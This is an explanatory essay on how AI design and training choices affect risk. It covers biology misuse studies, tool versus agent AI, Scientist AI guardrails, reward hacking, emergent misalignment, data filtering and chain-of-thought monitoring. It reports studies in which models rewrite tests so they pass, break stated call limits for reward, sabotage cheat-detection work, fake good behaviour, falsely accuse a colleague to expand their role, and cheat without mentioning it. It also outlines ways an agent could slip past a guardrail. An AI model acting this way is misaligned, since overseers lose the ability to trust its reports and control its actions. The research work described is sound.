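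In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that AI tools could already design simple structures such as toxins, but that none could design an entirely new virus, partly because the data to train such a tool did not exist. The bacterial viruses followed six months later. They show how quickly such a judgement can become outdated, though they don't contradict it, because the researchers started from a well-studied natural virus and the results harmed only bacteria.

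In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft and several partners reported a more direct problem. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and AI design tools could rewrite known harmful proteins so that some of this software missed them. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. They told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated software caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to be harmful.

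The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) cites a survey that judged 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools to have high potential for misuse. More than 60 per cent of those were fully open, and only 3 per cent of 375 tools in a related survey had any safeguards. The misuse ratings are experts' judgements of what the tools might make possible, not records of attacks. Still, the findings undercut the idea that a narrow system needs little oversight. The leading general chatbots, by contrast, have filters for dangerous biology. Their developers strengthened these filters in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models would help beginners make biological weapons.

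### What a chatbot adds for a beginner

Few people could do much with a genome model, because it takes training to use one well and a laboratory to act on its output, whereas anyone can question a chatbot. The worry about general systems in biology is therefore mostly about how many people they might help. Until recently, the evidence came from written tests, on which chatbots often outscored experts.

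Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested beginners in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use chatbots but none in the biology. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

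The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

But nine successes are too few to show that chatbots make no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with chatbots cutting a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with chatbots and 19 per cent without. They calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the much lower rates they found.

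The smaller measures point to a modest benefit. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If gains of that size compounded as in the five-step example, the advantage over three tasks would be nearly threefold. The estimate for the three central tasks together was only 1.3, perhaps because the most able participants would have succeeded at several steps anyway.

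The chatbots' mistakes partly explain why they helped so little. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells.

These results apply to the models of mid-2025. Participants mostly used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. Better models may stop giving wrong sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of these errors. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. At the pace METR's latest measurements suggest, the length of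 task that AI can complete doubled about four times between the end of the trial and November 2026. However, METR's tasks are done on computers, so the figure can't be applied to laboratory work, where manual skill may remain an obstacle for longer.

The trial was also easier in some ways than a real project would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified one of the hardest tasks, and never asked participants to combine the steps into a complete project. The results are poor grounds for either alarm about the models of 2025 or complacency about those of 2026.

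A general model can also operate narrow ones. A beginner who couldn't use a genome model alone might ask an agent to run it, interpret the output and correct the mistakes. A regulator who examined either system separately could miss the danger of using them together. The same applies to Drexler's services once a general system coordinates them.

### How much of the promise could narrow systems deliver?

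Aguirre claims that people can have almost everything they want from AI without building machines that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent all at once. He argues that because the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, it makes more sense to give them powerful tools than to build a million artificial ones. This is a weaker claim than saying that narrow systems alone would be enough, because the "Tool AI" he recommends includes general systems of roughly human ability, as long as people can reliably control them. His category of passive "oracles", which answer questions without acting, also includes such systems, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would likewise be general but not autonomous.

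AlphaFold is the best argument for narrow systems. It solved a problem that biologists had worked on for 50 years, at little cost and with little danger, and two million people used it. Aguirre adds that for almost any well-defined task, developers can probably devise a score and train a narrow system to outperform people. If the public mostly hopes AI will bring medicine, clean energy and better materials, perhaps developers could build narrow systems for one problem at a time.

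One argument for general systems is that few problems come with as much data or as clear a measure of success as AlphaFold's did. Its developers could train it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades and shared freely, and they could check its predictions against measured answers. No comparable set of correct answers exists for running a school or comforting a widower. Some tasks that look narrow also need broad knowledge. Aguirre himself gives the example of driving, where a car must cope with anything that enters the road. And much of what people now value in AI is its breadth. Someone who wants help with a tax form, a rash and a letter to the landlord is unlikely to look for three specialist programs.

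Slower progress would also mean more deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if general systems brought an effective vaccine five years sooner, forgoing them would lead to up to three million more deaths. No one has shown that general systems would speed up a vaccine, but Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer under his plan and calls this "a real cost". He replies that humanity can wait and still collect the benefits later, whereas it might not survive a mistake. That is true of humanity as a whole, but the people who died in the meantime would never receive those benefits.

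Narrow systems could probably deliver a large share of AI's promise in sciences with plentiful data and clear tests of success, but a much smaller share of its everyday usefulness. Some systems, like Drexler's translator, fall between narrow and general because they know a lot but do one job. Aguirre suggests building some of these by splitting a computing budget evenly between general training and a speciality. This would recover much of the usefulness of breadth but give up part of what makes AlphaFold safe. AlphaFold never learned to write a phishing email, so nobody has to stop it. A general model confined to translation may well know how to write one, in which case its safety depends on the people who confine it.

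## Are systems that only answer safer than systems that act?

A general model confined to one job may still be capable of many others. Another approach is to keep a system's knowledge as broad as possible but not let it act. The system answers questions, and a person decides what to do with the answers.

### Tool AI

The best-known early version of this idea comes from Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, assessed a charity that hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals compatible with human ones. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent, even if 100 experts had checked the goals, because nobody could test the theory behind them before relying on it. He suggested building "tools" instead of "agents".

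Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, choose another route or stay at home. A tool and an agent both use their data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then displays that action with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can replace the execution with a display wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and that almost all existing software allowed this. Neither of the tool's steps instructs it to bring anything about in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick its users.

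Karnofsky also considered the objection that competing teams would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He replied that a team reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair point against the charity, but it means that tool AI protects people only while everyone who could build an agent chooses not to or is stopped.

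### Why people might prefer agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AI would lose out to agents.

The first is economic. As a machine gets faster, human checking takes up a larger share of the total time, so removing it speeds up the process more. Suppose that a machine takes ten hours to do a task and a person takes one hour to check the result. Removing the check cuts the total time by only about 9 per cent, from eleven hours to ten. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes in six minutes, and removing the check makes the whole process eleven times faster. The person may also contribute less as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, Branwen reports that human judgement at first improved the results, but that by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong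 square, increasingly decided games. He adds that people who ask for directions mostly want to arrive, and would be happy not to drive.

The second reason is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning and computing. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a chemical starts to break down, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs roughly a thousand experiments if they are chosen at random, but only about ten if it can choose each one, because it can test the midpoint, discard half the range and repeat. Systems can also choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to work on a hard question. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and learned which moves won.

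Branwen's short proof that agents can't be worse than tools is that an agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. The proof also covers only performance, and an agent that performs at least as well as a tool can still be much more dangerous.

Products have largely developed as the economic argument predicted. ChatGPT appeared in 2022 as a system that answered in text, and by 2025 the leading companies were selling agents that used websites and wrote and ran code. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that agents make business sense because users want them. But people are still partly involved. In internal measurements OpenAI published in 2026, agents working alone still failed at most tasks of some kinds, so the company had a commercial reason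 to keep people involved. That reason will weaken as agents improve.

The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing any experiments. But their largest recent gains in mathematics and programming came after developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering, which is closer to what Branwen described.

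The learning argument supports a weaker conclusion than Branwen's title suggests. Most of the actions he lists, such as deciding where to look in an image or how long to calculate, happen inside the computer, so a system can take them and still only return an answer. Branwen replies that no firm boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings. Web search is a good example, because a system that can send queries to the internet can also send information out. But developers can still decide how much access to the outside world to give a system. Competition gives them a reason to allow more than is safe, and the system's need for that access to think well is a much smaller part of the pressure.

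### Three conditions for one kind of catastrophe

Whether answering is safer also depends on why a system gives the answers it does. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes three properties that together could make an AI system a threat to humanity's future. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

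Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans for an objective and understands power has a reason to seek it. If the system is also capable, the attempt is worth worrying about. He notes that such a system, unlike the contamination from a nuclear accident, would work against the people trying to contain it. AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only a Go board, so it doesn't meet the third condition.

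A system that only answers questions can meet all three. Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't require any particular freedom to act, since a system could choose its words for their effect on the reader. But a system that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one isn't planning in his sense unless it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own. So two systems could give the same advice, one because the advice is accurate and the other because of what the reader will do next. Karnofsky assumed that any tool would be the first kind. That assumption is reasonable for Google Maps, whose programmers wrote out the steps, but riskier for a model whose reasoning developed during training.

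Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect systems that plan: planning is useful, training a general planner may be the most efficient way to automate many tasks, and planning may emerge in a sophisticated system even if nobody intended it. He puts most weight on usefulness, and says he would be considerably reassured if systems that don't plan could do the same work. He is also wary of assuming that AI must do a task the way people do, because he thinks such predictions have a poor record.

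### Catastrophe without agency

One objection to focusing on these conditions is that people can supply the planning and awareness a machine lacks. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, had no goals and no understanding of politics. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and decided when to strike. A government could use a system with superhuman skill in hacking and persuasion in the same way to make its own power permanent, even if the system had no goals of its own.

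A very capable system that only answers questions might also give small groups the skill they need to kill many people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo planned for mass death and recruited trained scientists, but it lacked that skill. Its attempts to spread anthrax failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people.

This route to catastrophe requires less capable AI, so it could come sooner. It also has limits that an AI acting for itself would not face. One person can direct only so many systems, accomplices may reveal the plan, and police and intelligence agencies have long experience of watching people. Humanity could also recover from many of the disasters people could cause with such help, though perhaps not from an engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship.

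Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument covers one very specific worry and that AI could cause existential catastrophes in other ways. Like Aguirre's three properties, his conditions help assess the risk of losing control of an AI, but not the risk of people misusing it.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent design for a capable system without goals is "Scientist AI". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that explains the world without trying to change it. They don't think today's chatbots qualify, even when they only answer questions. A language model learns by predicting what people write, and people have goals, tell lies and try to protect themselves. *Simulators vs Agents* (2025), the introduction to a series of posts, describes language models as simulating patterns in text, so a model with no goals of its own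 may still behave like a character who has them.

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect that would explain a set of observations. It gives more weight to theories that predict the observations well and have short descriptions. In the standard version of this rule, each extra bit of description length halves a theory's starting weight. If someone writes that a drug is safe, the world model treats the fact that they wrote it as the observation and the drug being safe as one possible cause. Other possible causes include the writer being mistaken or being paid to say so.

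The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. In principle, it computes a weighted average of every theory's predictions. No computer could go through every theory, so a neural network would learn to estimate the average, partly by training on examples that the world model generates.

In an invented example, a hospital wants to delete some old files. One theory is that nobody uses them, and another, three bits longer, is that the backup system still needs them. Both fit the evidence equally well, so the shorter theory gets eight times the weight, 8/9 against 1/9. If the second theory is true, deleting the files has a 90 per cent chance of destroying patient records. A system that averages over both theories would put the risk at one-ninth of 90 per cent, or 10 per cent, while a system that used only the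 most likely theory would report almost no risk.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and the means to act, and that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI has no goals and very limited means. Its training rewards accurate explanations of fixed data and never depends on what happens in the world afterwards. It starts afresh with each question, so it has no memory for carrying a plan from one to the next.

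Predictions can still change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a forecast of survival might have saved it. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate, so a system free to choose between them would have power over the bank. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, which leaves a single right answer. A second copy of the system could then judge whether publishing that answer would do harm.

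They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its estimates would come closer to the one correct probability for each question. But that probability is correct only relative to the theories included in the world model, and they acknowledge that no feasible amount of computing could cover every possible theory. They would include every theory that scientists have already proposed, but this would help less with a danger that nobody has thought of.

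#### A check on agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would stop an agent from deleting the hospital's files. The guardrail would apply a stricter limit when the estimate is uncertain.

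The limit is hard to set because small risks add up. If the limit is 1 per cent and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a risk just below that, the guardrail could let through nearly 100 harmful actions a day even if it judged every risk correctly. An agent could also divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent, so the guardrail would have to judge what a series of actions would do together. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways round it. A company would then have to build and run a second very advanced system to check the first.

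The version they could build soonest has the weakest guarantees. They would further train an existing language model to propose explanations, so it might keep some of the human tendencies they want to avoid. The full design requires training a new system from scratch. Researchers have tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of the leading models. The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no experiments, so its case for safety rests on the design.

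Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to turn the plan into working systems. A convincing first result would be a guardrail that stops an agent's harmful actions, allows nearly all its useful ones, and still does both after skilled attackers have spent weeks trying to fool it. It would be much harder to show that such a system has no hidden goals, because a system with hidden goals might also pass that test.

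### A plan for a person to carry out

Suppose a hospital manager wants to halve the six-week wait for scans. An agent with access to the booking system might rearrange thousands of appointments overnight. A system that only answers would give the manager 20 steps to take, including opening on Saturdays, sending reminders and taking patients off the waiting list if they miss two phone calls.

A system that only answers questions poses less risk in several ways. It can't take actions, so it can't use a password left exposed, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A mistaken answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. If the system advises a manager to open on Saturdays, she can try it for a month and stop if it goes badly. If the system had goals of its own, it could pursue them only by persuading her.

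The plan may still be bad. Dropping people who miss two calls shortens the list partly by removing patients too ill to answer the phone. Branwen passes on a warning that a tool's summary might leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or put it in the most attractive light. The manager may notice at first, but she is likely to check less carefully as she comes to trust the system. If one plan in 50 has a serious flaw and she catches four out of five, one plan in 250 does harm. If the system stays the same but she later catches only one in five, four in 250 do.

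The best plan may also include giving the system more power. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the AI is itself one of the user's resources, and may be the most effective one. So the first step on the manager's list could be to connect the system to the booking software. The system wouldn't need ambition to recommend this, because the advice might be correct.

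Scientist AI would help with part of this. The manager could ask how likely each step is to delay a cancer diagnosis, and get a probability that took several theories into account. But she would have to think of the question. Bengio and colleagues accept that if she asked for a whole plan instead, the problems of systems that pursue goals may return. They also describe how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A short program could do this without the manager.

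Limiting a system to answering questions reduces the risk of misuse less than it reduces other risks. If the person asking wants to poison a reservoir, leaving the action to them offers no protection. Refusals, limits on access and the practical difficulty of the task still help, but they help just as much with an agent. Answers can also make other people's agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that language models which are largely harmless on their own could strengthen later agents that use them to plan.

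A hospital that uses a system that only answers mainly loses speed. When a patient cancels a scan at seven in the morning, an agent could offer the slot to others within a minute, while an answering system's advice can't be used until staff arrive and read it. If ten slots a week went unused for this reason, the hospital would lose about 500 scans a year, and some of the patients who waited longer as a result would already have cancer.

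Limiting AI to answering would sacrifice less in much of science. AlphaFold only answers, and biologists who spend months testing a protein lose almost nothing by choosing the protein themselves. Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI could design experiments and leave people to run them. The loss is greatest where events move faster than people can read, as in financial trading, computer security and war. The pressure to let systems act will be hardest to resist in those fields.

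## Does the way a system is trained change its danger?

Developers can refine the same model in two ways and end up with one version that cheats far more often than the other. The Chinese company DeepSeek did roughly this when it refined DeepSeek-V3 mainly by having it imitate examples of good answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested both on the same tasks and found that V3 exploited a loophole in 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 16 per cent for R1-Zero.

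DeepSeek's two processes also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. But the benchmark shows a gap in the same direction at other companies. The rate was 0.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.8 per cent for o1, which relied much more on reinforcement learning. At Google it was 0.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Imitation and reward

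When a model learns by imitation, it predicts the next word of a text, and the training program adjusts it to make the writer's actual word more likely. The adjustment doesn't depend on what the text would achieve in the world. The model may pick up cheating from people's writing, but this training doesn't reward it for tricks that work.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to repair some code. Two of them repair it, three rewrite the test so that it always passes, and the rest fail. All five pass the test and earn the same reward, so training strengthens the cheating more than the repairs, and the model cheats more often in the next round. Researchers call this reward hacking.

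The leading models are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, and the two interact. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports on models that first imitated a set of examples, about 1 per cent of which contained cheating. After a few hundred rounds of reinforcement learning, the larger models cheated nearly all the time, while models that had not seen the cheating examples did not.

A stricter check can remove the incentive. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which they had to find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". Some models just listed the eastbound trains. A lax checker accepts such a list because it gives the right answer for every train. The researchers detected this by renaming the trains, which leaves a real rule intact but makes a list useless.

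GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning on checked results, often took this shortcut. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not, never took it. GPT-5-mini took it more often when it reasoned for longer, going from 0 times at its low setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model by reinforcement learning, one with the lax checker and one with the strict one. Only the copy trained with the lax checker learned the shortcut, which is good evidence that the flawed check caused the cheating.

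Even a perfect measure of the work may not prevent rule-breaking, because a forbidden method sometimes gets more work done. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) gave a small model jobs to finish with a limited number of calls to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the model could finish more jobs and earn more reward by exceeding it. Breaking the rules earned more reward in only a quarter of the training tasks, but after 128 rounds of training, the model broke them for extra reward in 97.9 per cent of attempts on one task.

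To discourage cheating, Shen subtracted a fixed penalty from the score whenever the model broke a rule. If the best honest result earns 10 points and the best dishonest one earns 14, the penalty must be more than 4 points for the honest result to score higher. Shen tested the method on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the evidence and approvals required could change along the way. A model trained with the penalty finished without breaking a rule 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for one trained without it, and both completed all the work. The penalty only partly corrected models that had already learned to break rules. It also depended on software that recorded every violation, which a company can't count on in real use.

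### Does cheating spread?

A model that cheats on coding tests wastes a developer's time, but learning to cheat could also make it misbehave elsewhere, which would be more serious. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers took a model that had so far learned only from text and taught it several ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating, and tested how it behaved in unrelated situations.

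The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and at about the same time its behaviour got worse across the other tests. When they asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked a simple question about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear well behaved. Nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

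When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, a method called inoculation prompting, it still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This is probably because people's writing links cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so rewarding a model for cheating when it shouldn't also strengthens its tendency towards the others. Permitted cheating doesn't count as wrongdoing, so rewarding it would have less of this effect. Preventing the cheating altogether also worked, as did safety training on a wider range of situations.

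Anthropic's training tasks and Claude's parameters are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, using two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. All four models learned to cheat when the instructions described the tricks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Even in the worst of these runs, misbehaviour averaged only about 4 to 6 per cent across the tests, and the larger GPT-OSS model hardly changed.

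The smaller Olmo model behaved much worse after it learned ways to cheat from invented documents. In one test, a model at a trading firm could falsely accuse a colleague of breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. The smaller Olmo made the false accusation in 65 per cent of trials in one run and 39 per cent in another. Cheating may not explain all of this, because a copy that had no chance to cheat also behaved slightly worse than before. Other open models have learned to cheat at coding through reinforcement learning alone, without documents about cheating, and have shown almost no wider misbehaviour.

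Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues measured no such benefit from inoculation, perhaps because they had less misbehaviour to prevent. These experiments make it likely that cheating can spread in the way Anthropic described, but how far it spreads depends heavily on the model and on the text it was given beforehand.

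Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then described cheating favorably, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's stated opinions may therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

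Inoculation prompting may also hide some misbehaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on bad examples with prompts that made the behaviour seem acceptable. The models behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training prompt, sometimes even when the new prompt had the opposite meaning. Mixing bad examples with good ones had a similar result. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture in which 20 per cent of the examples contained insecure code, gave malicious answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 per cent when the researchers asked for the answers in the format of a computer program.

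These models learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning isn't the only kind of training that can spread bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misbehaviour, but still some, when the model learned from its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. This result matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its commercial training.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

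Training also determines what information a model can provide. A model that has never learned how to make a virus more infectious can't explain how to do it, even if a user gets around its safeguards. Evo 2's developers left viruses out of its training data for this reason, and researchers have since tried the same approach on language models.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on a full collection of text and the others on versions filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Software compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and the strictest filter dropped any text that contained at least two of them. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a final stage. In a gentler version, a second program reviewed the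 flagged documents in the final stage, and the filter removed 5 per cent of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology in tests of 53 other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. They may still be less useful to legitimate biologists, because a filter based on key terms also removes harmless papers.

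O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened one of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

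Ten thousand rounds took only about 17 hours on two specialised processors, so that number is not a large obstacle in itself. Getting the text may be harder. The documents and test questions the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering gives little protection when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, and an agent that can search the web may find such passages itself. A safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous topics helped with this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied passage. But if the information is easy to find, the model adds less to the danger, because a person could look it up too.

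Filtering is also better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. It could make a model less useful to a poisoner, but it probably wouldn't stop the model from cheating on a test. Models trained on less abusive text weren't consistently harder to make abusive, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

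How well filtering works on the leading models is still uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues studied small models and tested their knowledge with multiple-choice questions, not practical tasks. Several large developers say they filter their data, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that their published descriptions often omit how much they removed, which makes comparison difficult. It also says that models might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

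Newer methods are meant to reduce the drawbacks of filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) investigates removing individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine chosen knowledge to a part of the model that developers can remove. A company could then give trusted users the full model and everyone else the reduced one. So far the method has passed only modest tests, such as removing a small model's knowledge of Spanish.

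### Reasoning that people can read

When a model cheats in spite of its training, people are more likely to catch it if they can read its reasoning. That is how investigators discovered why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is useful partly because of how most language models work. A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed series of layers, which limits how much it can calculate in one pass. To solve a longer problem, it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back in on later passes. The text is therefore often part of the calculation.

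A "looped" model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. It sends the output of a group of layers back through the same layers several times before it produces any text. This output consists of numbers that people can't read, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, which gives companies a strong reason to adopt them. If the reasoning that led a looped model to tamper with a test took place during those passes, an overseer might see only the finished code.

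OpenAI used some looping in GPT-6 Astra. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited it so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. Several critics whom Kahn interviewed or quoted worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Pachocki expected that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor overall than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

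A model's written reasoning can be readable without being honest. In some of Golechha and colleagues' experiments, a model worked towards a genuine solution in its written reasoning and then cheated. This happened more often when training penalised the model strongly for departing from its earlier behaviour. OpenAI's researchers had found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it could learn to cheat without mentioning it. Companies that want to use written reasoning as evidence therefore have to be careful about what they reward in it. Still, an overseer can check even imperfect reasoning against what the model does, which provides much more evidence than the final answer alone.

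### Planning systems and brain-like systems

Some researchers expect larger differences from designs that nobody has yet built at scale. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues that language models are hard to control because they produce one token at a time and nothing forces the result to meet a requirement. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" proposes a system that would predict the results of possible actions, score them against its objectives and choose the best plan. Designers could add permanent objectives as guardrails, such as a heavy penalty for injuring someone. LeCun thinks this would make the system more controllable, because it could act only on plans that satisfied both its task and its guardrails.

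Some evidence suggests that this kind of planning works. In 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, reported that robot arms using its V-JEPA 2 model could pick up unfamiliar objects and place them elsewhere in new surroundings 65 to 80 per cent of the time. But success at moving objects tells us little about whether guardrails would hold in a far more capable system. No experiment appears to have compared such a planner with a language model of similar ability to see which stays within its limits more reliably.

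Shen's experiment suggests that if a guardrail works as a penalty, the penalty has to outweigh anything the system could gain by ignoring it. Designers could avoid this problem by ruling out certain plans instead, but they would still have to describe what to rule out. For example, a robot that must never touch anyone could still lock a child out of the kitchen to finish cooking sooner.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has criticised LeCun's proposal for leaving this kind of problem unsolved. In two 2025 essays, "Foom & Doom", he argues that future "brain-like" systems would be more dangerous than language models. Such systems would build their own understanding of the world from experience and choose plans according to the reward they expect. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating people, and pick up ordinary human habits in the process. A brain-like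 system would lack that source of restraint, so if its reward depended on profit, it would treat people well only when that was profitable. Humans learn from rewards too, but Byrnes thinks they have inborn social drives that make them care about one another, and nobody knows how to program an equivalent.

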